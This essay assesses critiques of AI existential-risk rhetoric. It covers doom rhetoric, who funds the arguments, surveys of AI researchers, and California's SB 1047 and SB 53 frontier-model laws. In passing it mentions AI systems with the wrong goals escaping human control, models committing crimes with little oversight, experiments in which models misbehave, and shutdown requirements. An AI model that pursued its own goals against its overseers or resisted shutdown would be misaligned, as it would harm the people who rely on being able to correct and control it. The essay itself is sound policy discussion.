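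Some of the paper's examples fit these signs very well. Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor, wanted an indefinite ban on AI and named it after a holy war against computers in the *Dune* novels. The columnist Peggy Noonan compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, wrote that "we need to panic about AI" and suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI.

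None of these three is an AI safety researcher. Only three of the paper's eight entries are for people who lead or founded AI safety organisations, although another is for a *Guardian* feature that includes essays by several people in the field. Max Tegmark, one of those leaders and founders, wrote that if superintelligence kills us, it will probably be because it became competent and had the wrong goals, rather than because it became evil or conscious. This is the same problem as the coffee robot. The passage contains no prophecy, film or proposal for a law, so it seems to be listed because of its conclusion.

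Other people have expressed great alarm in plain language. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT. He sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement would pass the test for rhetoric, but if he is wrong, it could mislead legislators more than Noonan's reference to the apple.

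As in 2015, the critics allege threat inflation without estimating the real danger. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that doomsday talk may do more harm than "the real probability of an AI overlord", but they give no figure for either. An essay from the Social Science Research Council tries to avoid the need for an estimate by reading the warnings as an old religious story in a new form, and concludes that they matter little for policy. But a danger can be real even if people have told stories about it for thousands of years, as they did about floods and plagues.

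### Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*

The most drastic proposal in the paper comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also worked. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use for AI, and track every advanced chip sold. Nations would sign an agreement to do this, and if a country outside it built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

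Yudkowsky at least admitted that his plan had drawbacks. States have also used force against dangerous technology before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and attacking a country that does could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. The proposal makes sense only to someone who, like Yudkowsky, is almost sure that everyone will die otherwise and that researchers will not solve the problem in time. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a 2022 post in which he called survival "unattainable".

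Few safety researchers go as far as this, though many are seriously worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

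Palisade admits it found its speakers through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree. The speakers are probably more worried than most of their colleagues, but they are far less certain than Yudkowsky. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk, and someone who thinks research can still help has a less drastic option than war.

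### Why the press prefers the worst case

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give a good explanation of why so many people have heard of Yudkowsky's unusual remedy, which is that alarming stories about AI attract readers. An editor at *The Guardian* found that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best. The investor Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* column warning of "God-like AI" was the paper's most-read story of the day. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blames shrinking newsrooms and the need for search traffic, which leave journalists little time to write anything more careful.

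Editors would have a reason to print headlines about extinction whether or not it was likely, so the number of such headlines is almost no evidence of its probability. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recommend that journalists explain how AI systems work and interview researchers outside the two extremes.

But the paper took most of its own examples from newspapers and magazines, where editors had already chosen the most striking voices. These examples alone would give a reader a poor idea of what safety researchers write for each other.

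### The price of frightening language

The paper's best argument holds even if there is a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Frightening language may still do harm, because legislators have little time and may neglect fraud or discrimination by algorithms while they discuss extinction. It can also change which policies seem reasonable. A licence for every large model looks moderate beside an airstrike, even if it would be a bad law. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues add that governments have passed some of their worst measures in times of great fear, citing the internment of Japanese people in the United States during the Second World War and the domestic spying programmes after 9/11.

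City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) repeats the complaint that mistaken predictions of disaster make it hard to advance important new technology. Broughel gives a calmer version of the argument in *Rules for Robots*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. He thinks existential risks "deserve to be evaluated carefully" and might need more aggressive remedies than everyday harms, but he objects that politicians propose agencies and licences before anyone has established what the problem is. His view is reasonable, and it also supports funding safety research, since someone has to evaluate the risks.

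Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about crowding out in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is good evidence about the public, but legislatures could still be spending too much time on extinction.

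The paper's own examples of government action suggest that ordinary harms were getting plenty of attention. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns. Senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for generative AI, partly to protect privacy and children. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count nearly 600 AI bills in the American states by April 2024, but they do not say how many concerned extinction. They also accept that most governments had not acted on the drastic proposals.

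Their best example is Hogarth. His column had imagined an "island", a secure facility, with all attempts to build godlike AI outside it made illegal. Two months later the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, so his alarming language had evidently not harmed his standing with ministers. But the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and has no power to ban them. A frightened government had funded safety research, which Atkinson had also recommended in 2016.

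The paper's comparison with electricity also supports a less drastic conclusion. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that society would have lost a great deal if policymakers had acted on the early panic about electric power. But policymakers in New York did act after an overhead wire killed a lineman in front of a crowd in 1889. The city cut down dangerous wires and made companies put their cables underground. Electricity still spread, and fewer people died from it.

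Weiss-Blatt and colleagues advise policymakers to base decisions on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". New York roughly followed that rule with the wires, which had already killed people. The rule works less well for a harm that might kill millions the first time it happens. It is also stricter than the innovation principle as Atkinson reads it. And it is hard to reconcile with their statement that AI can pose real threats, since a threat is a harm that has not happened yet.

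### Who pays

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues advise readers to ask what motivates anyone who makes extreme forecasts. They distinguish "Panic-as-a-Business", in which non-profits raise money to prevent doom, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise the power of their products by saying they fear them.

The sums on the non-profit side are large. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people and institutions to deal with "rogue AI", and was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in another cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in Congress,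 federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the people who advise legislators on AI may therefore be paid with money from a donor worried about extinction.

The paper has a table of the funders behind two open letters but none for the think tanks that employ its authors. Google's published list of the policy groups it supports has included ITIF and R Street, without the amounts. Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation of AI, announced more than $100 million in commitments in August 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its backers. Meta set up its own committees and promised tens of millions more. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

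Some people who fund or run AI safety groups also have ties to AI companies, so they could gain from AI's success as well as from fear of it. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety groups, led an early funding round for Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's AI company.

#### What a motive proves

A speaker's interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a legislator thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. A campaign group that depends on alarm has a 90 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and an 80 percent chance if it is not, so its warning should raise her estimate only to about 11 percent. A scientist with nothing to gain has a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not, so his warning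 alone should raise her estimate from 10 to 40 percent.

The group's warning gives her almost no evidence of danger, but it also gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10 percent. Someone who says the danger must be false because billionaires fund the people who warn about it is mistakenly treating an unreliable warning as evidence against the danger. The same reasoning applies when a think tank funded by technology companies calls a law ruinous.

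A reader can often check the argument without trusting anyone. The off-switch theorem is correct or incorrect regardless of who paid for it, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment in which a model misbehaves. Questioning motives is therefore much less effective against published research than against a forecast that rests on the speaker's judgement.

Funding can distort a field even if every researcher in it is honest, because it affects which questions people study. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Sayash Kapoor, who says that donors have "very strategically funded" the interest in existential risk. If donors pay for a hundred papers on how people might lose control of AI and nobody pays for papers on why they probably won't, a reader who counts papers will get the wrong impression. Funding sceptics too would be the best remedy.

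#### Fear as advertising

The marketing theory is plausible for companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" while selling the product. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies' pitch to investors centers on claims that AGI, a machine with roughly human-level general ability, will arrive soon. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the doomsday scenarios science fiction that helps the companies recruit a certain kind of employee.

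The theory works less well for people who have left AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, commercial interest sometimes makes people understate the danger. Outsiders cannot easily verify what he heard, but he had given up his job at the company his warnings would supposedly promote.

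Some people who still work at AI companies have also raised the question of their own motives. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another researcher in the Palisade interviews, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

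Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that the statement "raised the rhetorical panic level". Its comparison with nuclear war is alarming, but the statement has hardly any of their four signs. It contains no religious language or scenes from films and proposes no law.

Its brevity also made the signatures easier to interpret, because it is much harder to sign a single sentence about extinction and mean something else. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a much longer letter asking for a pause in AI development. When researchers interviewed some of its early signatories, most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are right that these people signed a letter expressing a fear they did not share.

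But the sentence gives no probability, and "priority" could mean anything from research grants to a ban. It is good evidence that leading researchers took the risk seriously, but readers can infer little from it about the size of the risk.

Bengio later set out his reasons in a July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Some people feared that talk of catastrophe would hurt work on present harms, and he replied that society should deal with both. He also rejected the charge that AI safety depends on a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies almost any sacrifice, because he thinks the probability is not tiny. Broughel makes a similar charge when he warns against "Pascal's mugging".

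That answer is right if his estimate of the probability is correct. The charge would be fair against someone who demanded a ban because of a one-in-a-billion chance, but people routinely insure against dangers much less likely than one in twenty. Other researchers' estimates therefore matter.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group that wrote up Etzioni's survey, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

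The main question is how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the results for the 2023 edition of the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 2,778 researchers to that earlier edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

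| | Survey of 2023 | Survey of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the question. Across all three versions in the newest survey, 1,489 people answered. Of these, 51 percent gave an estimate of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

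#### Criticisms of the surveys

The low response rate is the most serious weakness. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried had ignored the invitation. In the newest survey, about 760 people gave a probability of 10 percent or more, which is just over half of those who answered the question but less than 4 percent of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the people who did not answer think like those who did.

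Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk asked their audience nearly the same question. But the expert surveys may not be biased only towards pessimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

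Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some asked respondents to assume machines could outperform people at every task. The main extinction question does not ask for that assumption, although it may still suggest the idea to respondents. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5 or 10 percent for every version in 2023.

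Wording can still have an enormous effect. In the newest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, they answered 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so one of the answers must be badly wrong. Given this 56-year inconsistency, the researchers may not have precise views about extinction either.

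AI Impacts also has interests. It has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote for the issue of *Time* with "the end of humanity" on its cover. These are reasons to check the method, which anyone can do because AI Impacts publishes the questions and admits that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

The surveys are therefore too weak to establish that the risk is 10 percent. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts about extinction, and the question combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. But critics who say a threat is inflated need an estimate of its actual size, and the surveys are the closest available. Compared with their results, the statement of May 2023 is hard to call exaggerated, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty looks extreme.

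#### What the researchers want done

Researchers can think extinction possible without spending much time on it, and their fear of it has evidently not made them forget nearer harms. Portfolio mentions a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

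In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, but judged that practical precautions would reduce that number to five. Their definition of catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

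They may disagree about which precautions to take. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent chose the current pace and 34 percent chose slower. Only 9 percent chose "much slower", the answer closest to Yudkowsky's position.

Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how many people changed their minds.

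## California's SB 1047 and later laws: do safety rules stifle innovation?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest AI models. ITIF objected the same month, warning in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill "would unnecessarily hamper U.S. AI innovation". The critics were now attacking a legal limit on AI with thresholds and penalties, so the two sides could argue about how much of a burden it would be. Hardly any of the critics attacked safety research, and some argued in a letter that the bill would harm it.

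### What SB 1047 would have required

The legislature passed the bill in late August. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

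Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and explain in a written safety protocol how it would test for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep the results and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

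SB 1047 also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The bill required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

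The bill fell between the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. It would not have required developers to get a licence or prove a model harmless, but it would have let the state act against a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

### The objections

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made the fullest case against the bill, saying that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began. That requirement would have been the strong version of precaution, and no developer of a general-purpose model could have met it. But the letter addressed an earlier draft, which also threatened criminal liability and created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Legislators dropped both. The final text required "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law that a careful company can meet even if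 a criminal later misuses its product.

Some of the letter's objections still applied after the amendments. One was that computing power quickly gets cheaper. If one company spent $120 million on a model, and a rival later trained an equally powerful one when the same computing power cost $90 million, only the first company would have had to obey the bill. The letter called this "nonsensical", and as a way of preventing catastrophes it is. However, such a rule helps newcomers, because it burdens the first and largest developer and spares those who follow, whereas critics of regulation usually complain that it protects incumbents.

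The letter also defended open models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can run, study and change the model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models depend on this access, so a law that discouraged open releases could slow safety research. The bill's defenders needed to answer this objection, because a company that keeps its weights secret decides which outsiders may examine them.

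*Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from academics with 228 signatories, also predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and deter investors and small businesses. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, thought it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", as quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Few universities could spend $100 million on one model, so the danger to them was that companies would stop giving models away.

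### The defence

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) answered the critics on 7 August 2024 in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. Only developers who could spend $100 million on a model would have to comply, and many of them had already promised to take similar measures.

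They wrote that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is poor because a company has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers whether or not the risks exist, and it can reasonably object to paying for protection against imaginary ones.

Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li in an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He wanted the voluntary promises written into law so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage to careless ones. Some employees of AI companies also disagreed with their employers. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a statement by current and former staff of AI companies that testing for severe harms was "feasible and appropriate". Imbue, a smaller developer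 that expected it might one day have to comply, wrote on the campaign page *Support for SB 1047* that it could adopt robust safety practices and stay competitive. People who build the models can judge well whether a test is practical, though they would not have paid for it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether SB 1047 was stricter than European law. Bengio and colleagues called it less restrictive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on security, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Both claims have some truth. European law covers more models and more kinds of harm, but unlike SB 1047, it does not require a shutdown capability or put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

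### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but his main complaint was that the bill was based only on model size. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

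This objection is hard to reconcile with the worry about small firms. The size threshold kept the bill from applying to start-ups, and a law that also covered small but dangerous models would have applied to more of them.

ITIF welcomed the veto in *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), arguing that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation" and that narrow laws on specific problems such as deepfakes were better. Newsom had also asked for evidence. But he rejected ITIF's innovation principle, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing, which ITIF called misguided.

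Bengio and colleagues predicted that the mistake of weakening the bill would become more evident within a year, but it took longer. CSIS dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House, which had opposed safety rules, then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. It settled for a voluntary scheme.

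### The lighter laws that followed

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, summarized in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

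SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, mandatory audit or duty on computing clusters, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build evidence. This answers part of ITIF's complaint about SB 1047, since legislators can hardly base rules on test results that companies keep private.

Omaar (2025), writing for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, conceded in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* that SB 53 had some merits and would have been "imperfect but genuine progress" as a federal law. She objected that a single state had passed it, which would fragment the national market. Her complaint is much smaller than the one against SB 1047, because she accepts that a government may impose such duties.

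New York and Illinois passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. CSIS reports that the act ended up with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026.

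California has since moved back towards audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but doing so can reduce their legal liability. Days later he ordered work on further measures, including a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement.

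SB 813 also brought former opponents together. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had called SB 1047 "a chillingly vague enforcement regime" around reasonable measures, as quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Samuel Hammond of the same foundation joined Hinton, Bengio and Russell in signing Fathom's letter *The Merits of SB 813*, which praised the bill for raising safety standards while preserving innovation. At least some of the hostility to SB 1047 was therefore about its design.

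### Thierer's testimony of 2025

In his May 2025 testimony for the House subcommittee hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer said that American developers risked "getting squeezed" between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state rules.

He argued that Congress let the internet be "born free" in the 1990s, and that by 2022 the digital economy employed 8.9 million Americans, while Europe over-regulated and "decimated" its own technology sector. American states, he said, were now copying Europe, with more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. An entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage would face hundreds of conflicting definitions and liability threats. He asked Congress for a "learning period" in which states could not pass rules aimed at AI, and said existing laws on defective products, deception and discrimination would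 deal with any harm.

Thierer is right that a student with a new application cannot read hundreds of state laws, but most bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also wants a single national rule, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Thierer's example counts against broad state laws on everyday uses of AI, but hardly at all against laws like SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more computing than a student could use.

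One of his precedents supports a narrower moratorium than he wanted. He cites a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. That law limits the rules that protect the people aboard, who have agreed to take the risk. Operators still need a federal licence, which protects people on the ground. The people SB 1047 was meant to protect from a cyberattack or an engineered disease are like the people on the ground.

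### How a rule could slow innovation

#### Fixed costs

Compliance costs are hardest on small firms. If obeying a law costs $2 million a year in lawyers, testers and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue will barely notice, but one with $3 million may close, leaving the remaining firms with less competition.

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they calculated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. The loss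 is so large because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never launched would have become popular.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares deals in European and American start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American start-ups, the number of European deals per week fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 percent. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg) examines the outside technology, such as advertising tools, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent.

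These studies have limits. The app store changed in other ways during those years. The investment study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been postponing deals, and if some money moved from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates the total loss. The change in suppliers had faded by the end of 2018. The results also don't show that privacy law caused Europe's weakness in technology, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before 2018. Still, studies using three different methods found that a broad rule hurt small firms and newcomers, and it would be unwise to dismiss that evidence.

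The more an AI law resembles the GDPR, which applies to firms of almost any size that handle personal data, the more these results apply to it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which regulated the use of AI in decisions about people, came fairly close. The state's governor complained of "a complex compliance regime", as Thierer told Congress, and signed a lighter replacement in May 2026. Laws on frontier models affect very few companies. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom publish how much computation they use, but it is far below the thousands of developers that the GDPR affected.

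The thresholds therefore remove most of the mechanism the GDPR studies found. A start-up could still suffer if the large developers it depends on raised prices or released fewer models. It might also have to comply if it grew, but by then it could afford to.

#### Open models

The objection about open models is the strongest of the four. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can block a dangerous user. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. If the law holds the company responsible for what others do with the model, it may decide not to publish the weights.

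Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, compared AI models to word processors and web browsers, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody uses them for harm. He argued that if makers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with legal teams could make such tools. The comparison works for most uses of AI but less well for the harms in SB 1047, because a word processor does not help its user attack a power station.

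Wiener amended the bill to meet the objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes changes that limited key requirements to models under the developer's control and set the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. A developer would not have had to shut down copies that other people were running. The final text was apparently meant to keep the original developer responsible for copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and to make anyone who spent more a developer in their own right. But read literally, the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies covers only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which leaves it unclear who would have been responsible for the rest.

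Even with better drafting, the bill could have stopped some open releases, as Bengio accepted. He pointed out that people were using one open model to produce child abuse images on a massive scale, against its developer's terms, and that "we can never go back" after a release. The bill was meant to prevent the release of a model that could help build a biological weapon, but blocking a model that only might be dangerous would deprive researchers and small firms of something useful. Nobody has measured the size of that loss, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 does not forbid any release.

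#### Uncertainty

Vague duties can deter a company even when a court would eventually find that it had complied. SB 1047 relied on terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "other grave harms", which no court had applied to AI. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers, but the first few lawsuits would still have been unpredictable.

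Developers face uncertainty without a statute too. People who suffer harm can already sue for negligence, as Thierer's list of existing remedies implies, and judges would then have to decide, without guidance from legislators, what care a developer of advanced AI owes. SB 53's requirement to publish plans is much clearer than a duty of "reasonable care". No study seems to have measured whether either law made developers delay or cancel a model.

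#### Relocation

The coalition letter warned that SB 1047 could drive businesses out of California and reduce the state's tax revenue. Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, so California had a lot to lose. But the bill applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were based. A company that moved to Texas would have escaped the rules only if it also gave up its Californian customers, and Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd to expect large companies to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

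A developer could instead keep its offices in California and withhold a new model from people there. This is the more realistic risk.

### The record since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). As of early December, nobody appears to have published figures on what compliance costs a frontier developer, and there is no known case of one leaving California or withholding a model because of the law. RAISE does not apply until January 2027.

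In a debate on federal preemption of state AI laws on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports no example of a frontier developer that had withdrawn, though opponents of state laws would have good reason to publicise one. Schruers's clearest example of conflicting rules came from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep for that purpose.

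CCIA calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws hardly slow adoption, the government would not get most of these savings by overriding them.

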